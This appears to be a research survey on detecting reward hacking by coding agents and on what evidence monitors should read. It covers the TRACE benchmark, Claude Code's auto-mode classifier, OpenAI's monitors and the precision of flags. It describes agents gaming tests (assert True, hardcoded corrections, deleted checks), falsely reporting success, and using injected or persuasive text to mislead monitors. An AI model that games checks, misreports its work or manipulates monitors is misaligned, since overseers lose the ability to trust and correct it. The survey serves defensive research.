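The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) recommends updating the whole checking system as the agent improves. Among tasks based on real repositories, the team used a model to remove those with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the request. A monitor also examined the agent's commands, file access and edits for signs of cheating. With both in place, the share of benchmark tasks that the agent passed by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share it passed cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. Compared with training without the task filter, training with it improved the agent's results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

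Removing badly specified tasks should help with honest error as well. An agent that follows the instructions can fail a test that checks for something else, and would then be penalized for honest work. Among the behaviours the team tracked, overfitting to the visible tests appeared in 30 percent of training runs and could often be a mistake. Retrieving an existing solution appeared in only 4 percent but is much harder to do by accident. Runs that retrieved a solution passed more often than average, so a reward based only on tests would have reinforced the clearer kind of gaming.

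## One attempt or many: the TRACE benchmark

In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts each task several times, so a monitor used in training could read the attempts side by side. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether AI judges recognise gaming better when they read transcripts in groups. Its benchmark, TRACE, compares gaming with honest success, because the agents in the honest transcripts complete their tasks properly.

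### Invented transcripts

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each entire conversation in TRACE, including the user's messages, the agent's replies and the tool outputs, so no agent actually did the work. For a gamed transcript, the prompt specified a type of gaming, and Claude had to look up real incidents, invent a realistic project and let the gaming emerge gradually. For an honest transcript, Claude had to write a related task that the agent completed correctly and reported truthfully.

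Three software engineers then checked the transcripts and accepted about 81 percent. They agreed fairly well on which ones contained gaming, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. The final set has 268 gamed and 249 honest transcripts, averaging about 26 messages each.

Deshpande and colleagues sorted gaming into 54 types, which fall into four groups according to what the agent exploits.

| Target | What the agent does | Example |
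|---|---|---|
| Tests | Changes tests, recognises their inputs or handles only the cases they cover | Replaces a real check with `assert True` |
| Code quality | Writes degenerate or needlessly complex code, or inflates its style | Adds more lines of comments than of code |
| Information | Uses leaked hints or misuses tools | Finds the exact problem online and copies the solution |
| Running environment | Alters the program's state or exploits timing | Fills a cache with the expected results |

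The table version of the prime counter clearly belongs in the first group. Some types on the list are much less clearly gaming, such as repeating a calculation instead of saving its result, or using a slow algorithm where a faster one exists. Honest programmers do both all the time.

The prompt Claude received for gamed transcripts also included an instruction to make it seem that the assistant acted "without realizing the consequence or problem with it". If gaming requires that the agent had reason to know about the problem, some of these transcripts may show honest errors. A judge that labeled those transcripts as not gaming would score lower, even though its verdict would be defensible.

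### Scores for single transcripts and groups

Six models judged transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The share of honest transcripts was 25, 50 or 90 percent. The judges did not see the list of types, so they described any gaming in their own words. Claude Opus 4.5 then checked whether each description matched the label.

All the judges did better with groups of transcripts than with single ones. GPT-5.2 had the best "Detection Rate", which rose from 45 percent to 63 percent with groups. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 37 percent with single transcripts, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude improved most, by 34 points with groups of ten, though it is unclear whether that figure is for detecting gaming or naming its type.

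The Detection Rate is a macro F1 score, the average of one F1 score for gamed transcripts and another for honest ones, so despite its name it doesn't measure the share of gaming caught. With TRACE's overall mix, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33 percent, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50 percent. If GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on single transcripts, its score of 45 percent would mean that it caught only about one gamed transcript in eight. Claude raised no false alarms, so its score of less than 37 percent implies that it caught at most about 4 percent of gamed transcripts.

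The prompt may partly explain why these results are so low. Under the published prompt, the judge must compare "multiple agent trajectories" and find the outliers, and the paper gives no other version for single transcripts. A judge given only one transcript has nothing to compare it with, so it could reasonably report no outliers.

Quan and colleagues later gave cheaper models the same transcripts one at a time and asked how likely each was to contain gaming. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly classified 82.5 percent of the transcripts from TRACE and MALT combined. Even if all its mistakes were on TRACE, its macro F1 there would be about 64 percent, slightly above GPT-5.2's best score when given transcripts in groups. Comparing transcripts may still help, but the rise from 45 to 63 percent probably overstates how much. TRACE is still not easy. The small model Qwen3.5-4B had its lowest AUC,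 0.716, on TRACE out of the six datasets on which Quan and colleagues tested it.

### Five attempts at one task

Each TRACE transcript has its own invented task, so even the groups did not contain repeated attempts at one task. A group could show a judge what ordinary work looks like in general, but not what an ordinary solution to a particular problem looks like. Several attempts at one task should give the judge more evidence.

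Suppose five agents independently write the prime counter. One of them submits this:

```python
from math import log

def count_primes(n):
    corrections = {20: 1, 100: 3}  # known deviations
    return round(n / log(n)) + corrections.get(n, 0)
```

The formula n / log(n) approximates the number of primes up to n, so a judge that read only this attempt might accept the corrections as careful calibration. The other four attempts make that explanation less plausible.

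| Attempt | Method | Visible tests | Result for n = 127 (correct: 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tests every number for divisors | All pass | 31 |
| B | Crosses out multiples of each prime | All pass | 31 |
| C | Tests for divisors but leaves out n | All pass | 30 |
| D | Tests for divisors but counts 1 as prime; the agent reports the failures | All fail | 32 |
| E | Approximation with corrections | All pass | 26 |

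Attempts A and B show that an exact count was achievable, so there was no obvious need for E to approximate. C and D fail in an ordinary way, each through one small mistake in a general method. E instead corrects its formula on exactly the two tested inputs where the formula fails, which makes it exact on the tested inputs but poor elsewhere. For example, it returns 25 for n = 100 but 22 for n = 101, although the number of primes can never fall as n grows.

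An unusual attempt may still be honest. If four agents tested for divisors and the fifth crossed out multiples, the fifth would also stand out, even though its method is sound. Comparing attempts can show a judge which one to examine, but the judge still has to work out why it is different.

### Gaming in the form or the meaning of code

Deshpande and colleagues distinguish syntactic gaming, which is visible in the form of the code or tests, from semantic gaming, which follows the letter of a requirement but defeats its purpose. Deleting a failing test is syntactic gaming, while an example of semantic gaming is writing long, useless documentation to satisfy a rule that every function must be documented.

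The judges were much better at naming syntactic types of gaming than semantic ones. They scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 on matching the labelled type when it was syntactic, and 0 to 0.4 when it was semantic. The human reviewers did well on both.

A judge can recognise `assert True` as gaming from that line alone, because the check can never fail. It needs more information to recognise empty documentation as gaming, including what the documentation was for and whether the agent could have written something useful. In the prime-counting example, a lookup table is easy to see in the code, but the four-divisor rule looks like ordinary arithmetic until someone checks whether it works for every n.

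The experiment may exaggerate the difference. The judges' prompt gave mostly syntactic examples of gaming, such as changing tests and hardcoding outputs. Deshpande and colleagues also count it as a mistake when a judge calls degenerate code an engineering deficiency, which the judges still did when given a more explicit prompt. But poor code often is just an engineering deficiency, and without evidence of what the agent knew, the judge's reading may be better.

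### When the agent or user says the work is fine

Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 randomly chosen transcripts for each judge to see why it was right or wrong. Judges often missed gaming when the user in the transcript had accepted the work, giving reasons such as "the user explicitly accepted this". Judges were also too lenient when the agent admitted that its code was inefficient or that it had overused tools. The conference's lay summary of *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* also lists the agent's "false affirmations" as something that can sway a judge.

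A user's acceptance can be a good reason to clear an agent if the user knew what they were accepting. Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a slow program but instead raises the test's time limit from 30 to 300 seconds. If it explains this and the user agrees, the user has in effect changed the task. If it reports "timeout fixed" and the user replies "great", the user has approved a result without learning how the agent got it. A monitor with the transcript can check whether the agent disclosed the shortcut before the user accepted the work.

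The TRACE researchers did not measure how often assurances changed a verdict, but Advani measured their influence in customer-service tasks. Regardless of the real outcome, three judges rated runs with confident claims of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. When both kinds of run had failed, judges were consistently harsher on the agent that admitted it. Removing the closing message helped four of five judges slightly.

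Coding judges may be harder to sway when they can inspect the patch. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether judges assessing patches for real software issues also saw the agent's final message. The message did not make any of the three judges detectably more likely to accept a failed patch. These were ordinary final messages, though, and an agent trying to justify a shortcut might be more persuasive.

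An outside opinion can have a similar effect in the other direction. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge was falsely told that an expert had found an agent's work unsuccessful. The judge still confirmed, as it had without the false report, that the agent had moved all 21 files as required. But it then adopted a reading of the task that it called "debatable" and scored the work at 45 percent.

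### Where comparison stops helping

Comparing attempts works best when most of them are honest. In TRACE, every judge got better at naming the type of gaming as the honest share rose from 25 to 90 percent. That share can fall much lower during training. When a model hacks on nearly every prompt, as Yan and Hewitt's did in two tasks, a group of five attempts will often contain no honest example. If four of five prime-counting programs used correction tables, the honest one would be the outlier.

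A judge may also be biased towards giving every attempt the same label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model scores several solutions together to find the first error in each. The joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution was given the same label, regardless of where the errors were. TRACE did not test the opposite risk, that a judge told to find outliers will flag an attempt even when all of them are honest.

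One remedy is to compare different models on the same tasks. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that groups similar actions and highlights those that one model takes unusually often, so that a person can inspect them. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from real projects, the tool highlighted a cluster of version-history commands by MiniMax M2.5. The model had been copying the original code from the project's history. Its score dropped significantly after the researchers closed this loophole. The tool would have had more trouble if every model had copied the code equally often.

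Honest attempts can share errors too. Li points out that two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on largely the same tasks. If all five prime counters left out n, the bug would look normal, and a judge would need a held-out test to find it. But once the judge knows about the bug, its frequency is useful evidence about motive. If several independent agents make the same mistake, it is easy to make honestly, unless they all had the same incentive to take a shortcut.

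Reading more transcripts also takes more compute. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten transcripts because several judges could read at most 200,000 tokens, and going from five to ten brought smaller gains than going from one to five. Long inputs can make monitors less accurate.

Many real tasks have only one attempt. An investigator can sometimes rerun the agent, or can compare the run with a repaired version of itself. Kezendirane illustrates this comparison with three scripted runs of the order-matching task. Each run had a perfect visible score of 1, although only half the orders were correct. One agent made honest mistakes, one marked unfinished orders complete, and one removed unfinished orders from the report. Undoing the false completions or restoring the removed orders cut the visible score to 0.5. The honest run had no such action to undo, so its score stayed at 1.

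The same check works on attempt E. Without its corrections, the function returns 7 for n = 20 and 22 for n = 100, so it fails two of the three visible tests. The off-by-one version has no special cases to remove. But the reviewer has to suspect the right lines first, and other attempts would have helped the reviewer find them.

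## Hiding the agent's words and tool outputs: Claude Code's auto mode

The judges in TRACE read whole transcripts, including any assurance from the agent that its work was fine. Anthropic hides such assurances from the monitor in auto mode, which it introduced in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor is a language model classifier that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. The classifier looks for dangerous actions that the user did not authorise, so its error rates don't measure how well it detects gaming. But Anthropic has published its reasons for withholding evidence from a deployed monitor, and some of the drawbacks.

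### From permission prompts to a classifier

Claude Code normally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and people stop paying close attention when they click "approve" that often.

In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

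Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, meaning it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own. A prompt injection may have hijacked it. Or it may be misaligned and pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

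The classifier blocks the action in all four cases. In one incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier doesn't have to determine whether the agent misread the request or ignored its limits, because the deletion would do the same damage either way.

### How an agent's words can mislead a monitor

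Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might wrongly claim that the user had already agreed to a deletion, or that the files were its own. If the agent has made an honest mistake, it will usually believe what it says, which may make the claim more convincing.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured the effect of such text on judges of web-browsing agents. The researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning in 800 runs, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one run, the task required a booking from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the error when given the original reasoning. When the rewritten reasoning claimed that the site had confirmed the correct date, the same judge marked the run as a success.

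Invented progress of this kind made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V pass 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. The defences also often made judges reject more of the successful runs.

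Removing the text avoids this problem, but auto mode can't remove all of it. The classifier still reads the commands, which may contain code comments or commit messages that the agent wrote.

An agent's words can also reach the classifier through a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the work. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message in the subagent's transcript, so a task that the user never requested would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with the user's request. It also reviews the subagent's actions after the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

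### How a prompt injection can reach a monitor

A prompt injection in a file, web page or command output could mislead any monitor that reads it. Auto mode removes tool outputs from the classifier's input, so an injection in them can't reach the classifier directly.

An injection can still reach the agent, which has to read tool outputs to do its work. But the classifier often doesn't need to see the injection to stop the resulting action. If a planted instruction leads an agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can see that the agent is sending them and that the user never asked it to.

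Anthropic also uses a separate probe to scan tool outputs before the agent reads them. If the probe flags something suspicious, the agent receives a warning to return to the user's request. A successful attack would have to get past the probe, influence the agent and produce an action that the classifier labels both safe and authorised.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside test of these defences. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models gave in to an average of only 0.09 percent of attempts without auto mode. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these particular attacks, but very little evidence of how much auto mode added.

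In a 2026 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later the same month, a security researcher got past auto mode in a small number of runs with an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios.

### Which evidence worked best

Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier before choosing user messages and tool calls. The classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to affect the decision.

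A classifier that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for. Without the user's messages, it could not distinguish a deletion the user had requested from one the agent had chosen on its own.

These results support Anthropic's design, but Anthropic gives no figures for them. It also describes adding the messages and outputs at the same time, so the comparison can't show which one hurt performance. If the test set was the 52 real cases described elsewhere in the article, a difference of a few cases could have changed the ranking.

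Hiding tool outputs also means the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned. It may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs, or it may have made it up. The output of the earlier search would show which, but it is hidden from the classifier. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding tool outputs protects against injection.

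Anthropic's documentation describes a partial remedy for one common case. If a command would delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't see where the agent set that variable, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can then try again with the full path written out, which shows what the command would delete but not why the agent picked that folder.

### A quick filter and a slower check

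The classifier works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same evidence and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
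|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can clear an action but can't catch one that the first stage let through. It can therefore reduce false positives, but it adds a miss whenever it clears an action that should have been blocked. Among the 10,000 ordinary actions, the number wrongly blocked fell from about 850 to 40.

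That makes a block much stronger evidence that an action was dangerous and unauthorised. Its likelihood ratio rises from about 11 (93.4 ÷ 8.5) to about 208 (83 ÷ 0.4). The 17 percent miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate, because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. In that case, the classifier misread the user's own message, so hiding the agent's words could not have prevented the error.

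A false alarm does relatively little harm in this system. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### When the request is vague

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. Their 128 prompts led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's figure was 17 percent, and they attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks.

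Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 93 of the actions, because they were edits to project files. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the underlying files.

Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7 percent of the dangerous ones and 31.9 percent of the safe ones. A block was therefore essentially no evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. The classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how clearly the user has set the limits of the task.

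### Facts from the harness

By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier some facts that neither the agent nor a stranger had written. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and tells the classifier whether there are any. It reports new files even if the repository's settings would normally hide them. Claude Code also checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one repository could be a leak in another.

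Guo and colleagues would call this grounded evidence, because the reviewing side ran the check. It restores some of the information lost when auto mode hides tool outputs. A short status report also gives an attacker little room to plant instructions.

Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs to find the classifier's weaknesses. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic added explicit rules about sensitive data at the same time, so the new facts may account for only part of the improvement. The earlier 17 percent came from real overeager actions, so the 7 percent does not update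 it.

According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a monitor needs enough context to make its decision, but more text adds cost and delay, increases the risk of injection, and can make the monitor less accurate.

### Running the command first

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea of checked facts to the effects of a command. Its system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with no network access, and records what changes. An AI approver then reads a short report of those changes. Caper keeps the changes if the approver accepts them; otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

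The test used 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The test varied the evidence that the same approver model used to make its decisions.

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
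| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the full dialogue made the approver more cautious, so it prevented more harm but also blocked more harmless commands. Asking a model to predict the effects prevented still more harm but didn't reduce false blocks. Only the observed effects let the approver tell the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. In one database task, for example, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes during a supposedly routine update.

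The tasks favour this approach because the two versions of each command look identical until someone runs or inspects the tool. The harm was also fairly obvious once it was visible, which may be why the approver did so well without seeing the user's request. In other tasks, the same deletion could be what the user wanted.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 6.9 percent when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code. Caper is still vulnerable, because a tool could behave differently on a later run, and an attacker could plant text in Caper's report, which includes excerpts from changed files. The experiment did not include an attacker who knew about Caper.

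### The classifier compared with people

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that auto mode had allowed.

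People also became less careful as they saw more prompts, rejecting about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in this study. The result is strong evidence against relying on people to approve a long series of routine commands, but weaker evidence about a reviewer who studies one change. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

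### OpenAI's two monitors

OpenAI has made different choices about what its monitors read. Like auto mode, the Auto-review feature it released in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex decides whether to allow actions before they happen. The internal monitor it described in March 2026 reads the runs of OpenAI's own coding agents afterwards.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitor |
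|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Tool outputs | No | Yes, where relevant | Yes |
| Timing | Before a risky action | Before an action outside the sandbox | After the run |
| Result of a flag | Blocks the action | Blocks the action | Alerts human reviewers in serious cases |

Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use. A second agent reviews its requests to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer can also look things up for itself, though it rarely does.

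*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After those rejections, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions. It caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections in three categories, including attempts to reveal secrets, and 90.2 percent when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the cases were different. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking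 request or do its damage inside the sandbox, and they recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

OpenAI's internal monitor does this. In March 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covered 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic. Serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a similar arrangement at other AI companies, where people review what the monitor flags and decide how to respond.

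This monitor reads everything, so it is exposed to both dangers that auto mode is designed to avoid. Human review protects agents against false alarms, but it can't correct a miss in a run that nobody sees. A monitor may also be too lenient towards a model like itself. OpenAI reduces that risk by having several models, including older ones, check each run.

The full record also lets OpenAI examine its agents' motives. At the time, it reported that they were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions, but that it had seen no sign of goals beyond the task. The motive was still unclear in some cases. In one, an agent received hundreds of automated requests for the time and began writing prompt injections to the supposed user. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

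Anthropic found that the agent's words made its classifier worse, while *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, found that reading the agent's reasoning made monitors better. The two results are compatible because the monitors had different tasks. A classifier can often decide whether the user authorised an action without knowing the agent's reason for it, but the reason matters much more when a monitor has to work out what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic describes its classifier and monitors that read reasoning as complementary.

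### What carries over to gaming

Auto mode would not normally review any version of the prime counter, because writing one only requires an edit to a project file. The documentation includes rules against disabling automatic checks or weakening tests that protect security. But these rules can apply only to actions that reach the classifier, such as shell commands, and most gaming of tests doesn't require such an action.

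A block is also poor evidence of motive, since honest mistakes and misaligned actions can both trigger it. The limits on what auto mode's classifier sees would make motive especially hard to judge. If the agent ran the four-divisor prime counter on 127, the classifier would see the command but not the wrong answer, 32, which would be the best evidence that the agent knew about the fault. The classifier also doesn't see read-only actions, so its input wouldn't show whether the agent had opened an answer key.

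Advani tested judges that saw similar information on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps. The judges read the agent's calls to the apps, sometimes with the user's task, and had to distinguish runs where the agent wrongly reported success from runs where it admitted failure. The best AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Without the agent's messages, the judges tended to treat a longer series of actions as a sign of success. Hiding the agent's words removes one source of error, but the judge still needs good evidence in place of those words.

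A coding harness could provide some of that evidence by recording each test's input, expected answer and actual answer, and the step at which the agent saw the result. For the four-divisor version, a monitor would learn that the agent had seen a test return 32 instead of 31 and submitted the code anyway. The monitor would not need to read the rest of the output, where a stranger's instructions might be hidden. The harness could also list the files the agent opened without passing on their contents.

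The two-stage design should also work for detecting gaming, with the same risk of missing more cases. A careful second stage may be even more valuable here, because a false accusation of gaming usually does more harm than one retry.

Auto mode's current consent rule would also be useful. Under it, a user's approval clears a dangerous action only if the user names the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. For the slow program whose time limit the agent raised, the user would have to approve the higher limit explicitly.

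## Comparing the evidence and choosing what to show a monitor

Anthropic's auto mode classifier reads very little of an agent's run, while OpenAI's internal monitor reads nearly all of it. Each choice suits the decision the monitor supports. Differences in purpose and method also explain much of the disagreement between the other studies. For example, Kumar found that added context made code reviews worse, while Trębacz and colleagues found that repository access and code execution made them better.

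The studies agree most clearly that checked evidence helps reviewers. In the study by Guo and colleagues, official test results made five of the six reviewers more accurate, while unchecked notes made reviewers reject more of everything. Like the test results, Caper's reports of what a command had changed worked well because the reviewing side had observed the facts itself.

The studies differ most in their comparison groups. Guo, Kumar, Trębacz and their colleagues measured how well reviewers find defects. Bercovich and colleagues compared gaming with honest success, as did Deshpande and colleagues. Deshpande's judges did better when they read transcripts in groups. Gabor and colleagues included honest failures, but only 5 of their 435 submissions to well-posed problems were gamed. The table's column on honest error therefore relies more on inference than its column on gaming does.

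| Evidence | What it adds against gaming | What it adds against honest error | Cost | Who can write into it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task text and instructions | Shows what counts as a shortcut, and whether the agent could give up | Shows which requirement the code misses | Very low | User, sometimes an outsider | Moderate, partly from permission monitors |
| Final code and diff | Exposes lookup tables, special cases and edited tests | Shows faulty lines but hides omissions | Low, often a few thousand tokens | Agent | Good for blatant gaming, weak for motive |
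| Repository, with lookup | May show where a suspicious value came from | Reduces false alarms | High | Users and third parties, and the agent during its run | Moderate for defects, untested for gaming |
| Visible tests | Show what a shortcut was built to pass | Catch some ordinary bugs | Low | User, and the agent if it can edit them | Strong evidence that a pass proves little |
| Held-out tests | Expose code that fits only the visible tests | Expose the same kind of failure, whatever its cause | Low to run, higher to write | Reviewing side, if it keeps them secret | Strong for defects, weak for motive |
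| Harness records | Show edited tests, opened answer keys and ignored failures | Show time limits and broken tools | Low as a short list of facts | Harness, though the agent chooses the commands | Moderate |
| Full tool outputs | Show whether the agent saw a wrong answer | Show whether a failure was easy to miss | High | Programs, outsiders and the agent | Mixed |
| Reasoning trace | May state a plan to cheat | May contain the false belief behind a defect | High | Agent, under the influence of its training | Good for candid agents, poor after some faulty rewards |
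| Agent's summary | May contradict the record | May admit missing work | Very low | Agent | Mixed |
| Unchecked notes | Point to places worth checking | May name the missing piece | Moderate | Note-writing program, partly from the agent's text | Good evidence that they raise false alarms |
| Other attempts | Make an unusual shortcut stand out | Show which mistakes are common | Very high | The same agent or others | Weak, because TRACE had no repeated tasks |
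| Internal states | Can reveal attempted shortcuts | Little tested | Milliseconds, but needs access to the model | Training can change them | Moderate on narrow tasks |

The evidence that is hardest to manipulate reveals little about motive. An agent can't change the result of a secret test after submitting its code, but the result doesn't show why the code failed. Most evidence about motive comes from the agent's own words and choices.

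What the agent says is still useful if someone checks it. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents' self-reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions the researchers had planted. But the same paper cites SEVRA-BENCH, a benchmark in which persuasive pull-request descriptions got AI reviewers to approve changes that undid security fixes. A monitor can follow up on problems the agent admits to and verify its claims that the work is sound.

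### How rare gaming affects a flag

Most flags will be wrong if gaming is rare, even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and games 200 of them, or 2 percent. A monitor with a 5 percent false positive rate wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. The table combines these numbers with the true positive rates from Terminal Wrench.

| What the monitor reads | True positive rate | Gamed runs caught | Gamed runs missed | False alarms | Precision |
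|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.82 | 165 | 35 | 490 | 25% |
| Run with rewritten reasoning | 0.62 | 124 | 76 | 490 | 20% |
| Run without commentary | 0.44 | 88 | 112 | 490 | 15% |

This calculation is only an illustration, because the rates come from one dataset, the full runs apparently still contained the prompt to cheat, and every honest run had succeeded. If 1,000 of the 9,800 honest runs had failed instead, and the monitor had flagged 20 percent of those failures, false alarms would rise to 640 and precision for the full runs would fall from 25 to 20 percent.

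At 2 percent gaming, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 49 to have an even chance of being right. The full runs give a ratio of about 16. Reducing false alarms can help more than catching extra cases. For example, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, a monitor that caught only 88 gamed runs would raise 98 false alarms, and 47 percent of its flags would be right.

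The share of gaming also depends heavily on the tasks. In EvilGenie, agents gamed about 1 percent of their submissions to well-posed problems and a third of their submissions to problems with faulty tests. At the full-run rates from Terminal Wrench, a monitor's precision would be about 16 percent on the well-posed problems and 89 percent on the faulty ones. Faulty tests also give agents more of an excuse, so a flag on those problems is probably correct but may overstate how serious the gaming was.

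The monitor is hard to test because gaming is rare. A random sample of 100 runs would contain about two gamed runs, so missing one would change the measured true positive rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak uses a similar example to recommend oversampling rare cases, then weighting the results to match their real frequency.

### When a finding is worth raising

Whether a 25 percent chance of being right is good enough depends on what happens next. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of showing a finding to a person:

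value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reviewer should raise a finding if the value is positive. Suppose a correct finding saves 120 minutes of later work, a person needs 10 minutes to check any finding, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through needless changes and lost trust. At the full runs' 25 percent precision, the value is 30 − 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, so the average finding is just worth raising. At the 15 percent precision of the runs without commentary, the value is 18 − 10 − 17 = −9 minutes, so the average finding is not worth raising.

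Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth raising:

minimum P(correct) = (checking cost + false alarm cost) ÷ (cost saved + false alarm cost)

The minimum here is 30 ÷ 140, or about 21 percent. If a false alarm meant wrongly accusing an agent of gaming and led to 200 minutes of misdirected investigation, the minimum would rise to 66 percent. In training, where no person checks each flag and a false alarm might waste only one run, the minimum could be very low. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks in training for this reason, but want a deployed reviewer to raise fewer, more reliable findings.

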